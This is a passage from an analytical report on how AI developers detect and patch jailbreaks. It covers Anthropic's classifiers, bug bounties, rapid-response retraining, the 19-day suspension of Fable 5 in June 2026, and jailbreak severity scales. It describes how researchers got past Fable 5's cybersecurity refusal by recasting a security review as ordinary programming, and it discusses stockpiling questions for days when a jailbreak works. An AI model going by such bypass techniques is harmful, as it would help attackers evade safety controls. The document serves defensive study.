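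The harm from one missed cyberattack is harder to judge, partly because attacks move at different speeds. If a criminal spends several weeks exploring a company's network, both the company and the developer have time to notice. The company can disconnect machines and restore files from backups, though it can't make stolen data secret again. An automated attack may leave much less time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 can do long software engineering tasks well without constant direction, and some of those skills would be useful in an attack.

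The number of possible attackers is also growing. WDBO (2026) reports Anthropic's view that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require advanced skills, and that individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. More attackers raise the number of harmful uses per day in the formula, even if each jailbreak lasts no longer than before.

People disagree about whether cyberattacks count as catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left them out of its main threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) called this odd but accepted that there is an argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. The answer probably depends on the target. Stealing a company's customer records is closer to fraud, while disabling a power grid in winter could kill people before anyone could patch the model.

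Chemical and biological weapons differ in how quickly the harm grows. Anthropic thinks chemical attacks would probably have to be repeated many times to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene. A patch after the first attack could still prevent most of the harm. But a single release of a pathogen that spreads from person to person could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also says there may be no early warning signs, so the developer may not know to patch the safeguards until it is too late.

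Before a novice releases a pathogen, however, the project may be easier to interrupt than a cyberattack, because it takes much longer. This makes identity checks especially valuable. If the developer discovers a jailbreak in the second month and finds that one user used it to ask forty questions about a pathogen, a patch will stop further help but can't take back the earlier answers. With the user's name, the police can still stop the project.

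### Models that nobody can patch

All these ways of reacting depend on the developer running the model. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them and run a private copy. The developer can publish a safer version later but can't ban users or make them replace the old one, so a jailbreak that works on the old version will keep working on those copies. Users may not need a jailbreak, because they can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing.

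Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to models that the developer hosts. If someone steals the weights of one of these models, the developer can't patch the stolen copy. Anthropic believes its security would make it difficult for most attackers to steal the weights, but that claim excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers.

Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by patching a closed model. The patches matter while the closed model can give dangerous help that no open model can. If open models are a year behind, good safeguards on a newly dangerous closed model give society about a year before people can get the same help elsewhere. That year could be very valuable, but patching the closed model faster won't extend it.

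The lag that matters is the time until an open model becomes dangerous, and that may happen well before it matches the best closed one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 17 months before October 2026, it could no longer rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards against biological misuse. If open models are less than 17 months behind in biology, one with similar abilities already exists. That model might not be dangerous, because Anthropic remains uncertain how much real help Opus 4 could give. General test scores may not show whether a model is dangerous either, since its developer could have left the most dangerous material out of its training data.

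Leaving that material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with an open model after release. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how well this works, partly because knowledge useful for weapons is often also useful for legitimate science. The alternative is to train the model on the material and then try to remove the knowledge, but they report that current removal methods are fragile and that others have found ways around them.

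Society can also prepare for misuse that no developer can stop. In the uplift model, this preparation lowers an attacker's chance of success or the damage from a successful attack. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. Such measures protect people whichever language model the attacker used, even if its developer doesn't know about the jailbreak.

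## Patching in frontier systems and the Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

Developers of the most capable models try to stop most jailbreaks with a strong static defence and patch the few that get through. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it combines the two. In June 2026 a report of a jailbreak in its Claude Fable 5 model led the US government to intervene before the company had a patch.

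### The layers around Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company aimed to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to such weapons. It does not claim that the company could block every jailbreak.

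The static part of the defence consists of classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. Before the release, Anthropic produced about 10,000 test examples by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of these examples. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had drawn detailed answers in earlier testing. The previous version, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1%. Both tests used existing attacks, so they provide little evidence about new ones.

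Real-time classifiers have to be fast and fairly cheap because they run on every conversation. An early version increased computing costs by 23.7%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. Offline monitoring then looks for attacks the classifiers missed.

Anthropic also offered a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and paid more for better and broader ones. A skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. Researchers had to apply for an invitation. The company hired outside firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It planned to compare the prices there with its bounty, which it might raise if criminals were paying more.

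The bounty can also help a developer test its monitoring. A developer usually can't tell how many attacks its monitoring misses, because nobody has labelled them. But it knows that people in the bounty programme are attacking the model, so it can count how many of them the monitoring flags. Anthropic planned to do this. The test may overstate how well the monitoring works, since bounty hunters have no reason to hide.

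When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak through any of these channels, it considers how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what a fix would require and how the fix would affect honest users. It can often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days. If the jailbreak exposes a more basic weakness, the company may have to develop a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

Anthropic expected all this to leave a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which could still mean 36 to 73 days a year. At that rate, someone who needed the model's help on 60 separate days would take 10 to 20 months instead of two, but someone who could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked would lose much less time.

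The estimate is a forecast, and it leaves out jailbreaks that their finders keep private. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find one well before bounty hunters and hobbyists did. That judgment depends on the overlap between harmless and malicious users that Peng and colleagues discussed but did not test.

Some evidence suggests that even a working jailbreak is slow to use. In the February 2025 contest, the four people who answered all eight questions each spent at least 33 hours on them, and 50 on average. After answering seven, they still needed at least three hours for the eighth, even with the automatic grader's feedback. At three hours each, 60 more questions would take 180 hours. Successful answers contained about 69% as much of the expected detail as answers from a model without safeguards, but participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they could probably have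 obtained more detail.

Static defences still vary between developers. The security company Gray Swan runs jailbreak attacks on new models and publishes how often a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that 1.4% of attempts got past the chemical weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

### What the test of rapid response measured

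To test proliferation, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had written while attacking earlier classifiers. It split them by date and trained a classifier on variants it generated from the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is closer to real use than the 2024 benchmark, in which researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, because the later prompts are what people went on to write. But those people had not faced the patched classifier, so the test measures how well a patch covers the attacks they would have tried next anyway, not what they would try once their usual methods stopped working. Some testers may also have contributed similar prompts to both halves.

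The patch made the classifier stricter about advanced but harmless biology. On the biology questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by generating more examples of harmless biology, as Sangfor does with each of its updates.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. If a patch took the full ten days, training and evaluation would take only about 1% of that time. Anthropic would therefore save far more time by speeding up deployment than by speeding up training.

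### Retraining from a written list of rules

Proliferation teaches a classifier to recognise new disguises for requests that it should already block. To change which requests the classifier blocks, the developer has to edit the constitution, the list of uses from which it generates training examples. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three groups of uses in this list: those the company prohibits, those that may be acceptable but are relevant to weapons, and those it clearly permits. After any change to the list, Anthropic generates new example requests and answers for each group and retrains the classifier.

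Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026. It had released the model with almost all biology questions blocked and redirected to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts. They generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught requests that were harmful or could serve either research or weapons.

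In the company's tests, the update sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so it is hard to tell whether the change reduced safety. Training a classifier can take less than an hour, so most of the work evidently went into deciding what to allow.

A developer that starts with strict safeguards can learn from wrongly blocked requests instead of successful attacks. Barth and colleagues' case for reaction requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Wrongly blocking a biology question is very unlikely to be, so a developer can safely react to complaints from honest users even in a field where waiting to react to attacks would be too dangerous. It still has to avoid relaxing the rules too far. Strict safeguards also hinder honest users. Biologists could do little with Fable 5 for its first two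 months, and Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional research even after the update.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. In its launch post, Anthropic said that it had made Fable 5's safeguards stricter than ideal and planned to reduce false positives later.

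Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had found a way past some of the cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026).

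Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few forbidden requests. CNAS (2026), a think tank, contrasts this with "Do Anything Now", a universal jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days that people could add to almost any forbidden request.

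The two sides did not agree, and on the evening of Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off access for foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

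Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed sources. Officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, and they were concerned about foreign access. Semafor reported that they also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials had never mentioned Chinese access in their talks and that it blocks its products inside China. A group could still get around such a block by connecting through another country.

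Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after suspending it.

According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, OpenAI decided before Fable 5 returned to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages, apparently because of the suspension. A staged release gives a developer time to find and patch jailbreaks while relatively few people have access to the model.

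### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave nobody a new capability. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Weaker models that Anthropic tested, such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

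Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, says she was the only outside expert to read the report. She maintains in Techzine's *'Fix this code'* that there was no jailbreak. Testers gave the models code with publicly known flaws and asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused. It complied when they presented the task as ordinary programming, and after a few more steps it wrote test scripts. Moussouris considers this standard defensive security work.

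Still, other models are likely to find flaws that are already public, so matching Fable 5 on these doesn't show whether the same rewording would have helped someone find a flaw that only Fable 5 could detect. Anthropic says that the method exposed no unique capability, and the model's other safeguards may well have prevented it from doing so. But officials who had about a day to decide could reasonably have worried about what else the method might expose.

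The suspension limited the exposure window to about three days. If Anthropic had left the model running and taken ten days to patch it, the window would have been about 13 days. The government's order therefore prevented up to ten days of exposure, but it left every user without the model for 19 days. If Anthropic is right that other available models could do the same things, those ten days would have added almost no harm.

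Moussouris argues that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, who could use open or Chinese models that it did not cover. She and more than a hundred other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order.

Anthropic was already sending nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. If the bypass had been in biology, the company might have had the less drastic option of continuing to do so until it had a patch. But the Amazon method looked like everyday programming, and sending programming requests to a weaker model would have removed much of what people used Fable 5 for.

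### Who found it and who could fix it

People who apparently meant no harm found the bypass within two days, about as fast as a developer could hope for. But the method was simple, and many people would probably have found it independently. Their speed is weak evidence of how soon well-meaning testers would find a difficult jailbreak that a skilled attacker had kept private.

If a group linked to China did use the method, malicious users found it as quickly as harmless ones did. That would support the idea that both kinds of user find the same easy jailbreaks, but it would also mean that a harmless user's report may come too late to prevent the first misuse. Whether or not that group used the method, Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers.

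The case also shows that it matters who receives a report. Amazon's findings reached senior officials, who could restrict access to the model but could not patch it. Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and has promised to create a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government of them.

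### A patch for one technique

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only the reported technique, and patches in the 2024 benchmark worked less well on variants of an attack.

The evidence is better for Fable 5's safeguards as a whole, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the patch. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published four weeks after the model returned, found no reliable jailbreak of the model.

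When the new classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the patch may have withheld very little about them. The patch would be more useful against someone looking for flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

The patch also made the model worse for honest users. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about false positives before the new filter began rejecting more harmless programming tasks. Suppose that each day programmers send a million harmless requests to repair code, and attackers send 100 that look similar. If the patch blocks another 0.5% of the harmless requests, it stops 5,000 of them a day to catch at most 100 attacks.

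Spam filters had an easier task with disguises such as letters written as numeric codes, because legitimate mail rarely contained them. Programmers routinely ask models to repair code, so a classifier can infer little from the wording of such a request alone. The classifier has to judge what the code is for, or the model's developer has to know who is asking.

Anthropic later relaxed the rule and allowed much of what the June patch had blocked. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cybersecurity safeguards of the next version, Fable 5.1, produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities. Users still can't use it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic had patched quickly under pressure from the government and worked out only afterwards what it wanted to forbid.

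### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from informational (0) to critical (4), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

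The level depends on four scores. Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth measures how many different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Staff add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise, for instance if no patch is likely soon, but not lower.

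The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar system in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0, which scores each factor from 0 to 3.

| Factor (Anthropic's name in brackets where it differs) | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
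| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope (breadth) | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment (ease of weaponization) | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery (discoverability) | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

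The Forum groups the first two factors as severity and the last two as likelihood. It invited comments until 21 December and advised companies not to rely on the system before then.

Both systems measure capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A falling score means the jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do, though the attacks themselves may be as harmful as before.

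In Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is informational, the lowest category, whatever its other scores. By the company's account of its tests, the Amazon bypass would probably have been in this category. A shared scale might therefore have prevented the suspension. But the developer has an interest in a low score, and the government had no reason to accept one from Anthropic alone. Anthropic has since offered to let designated government partners test new models and safeguards before release, so officials could make their own assessment.

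Adding scores can also hide the most dangerous cases. On the Forum's scale, a private jailbreak that fully unlocks a model for one kind of attack, but is hard to find and needs an expert to run, might score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0. A published trick that offers slightly more than existing tools might score 1 + 0 + 0 + 3. The trick would get the higher total, although an expert could do far more damage with the private jailbreak and the developer is less likely to learn of it. The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, which should help separate the two cases, while Anthropic's draft relies on staff to raise the level.

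For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The promise sets no deadline for finishing the work and doesn't cover the time it takes to confirm the severity. Anthropic, the government and their partners spent about two weeks reviewing the Amazon report. They would presumably move much faster in an emergency, but in Anthropic's example the first attack succeeds before the response begins.
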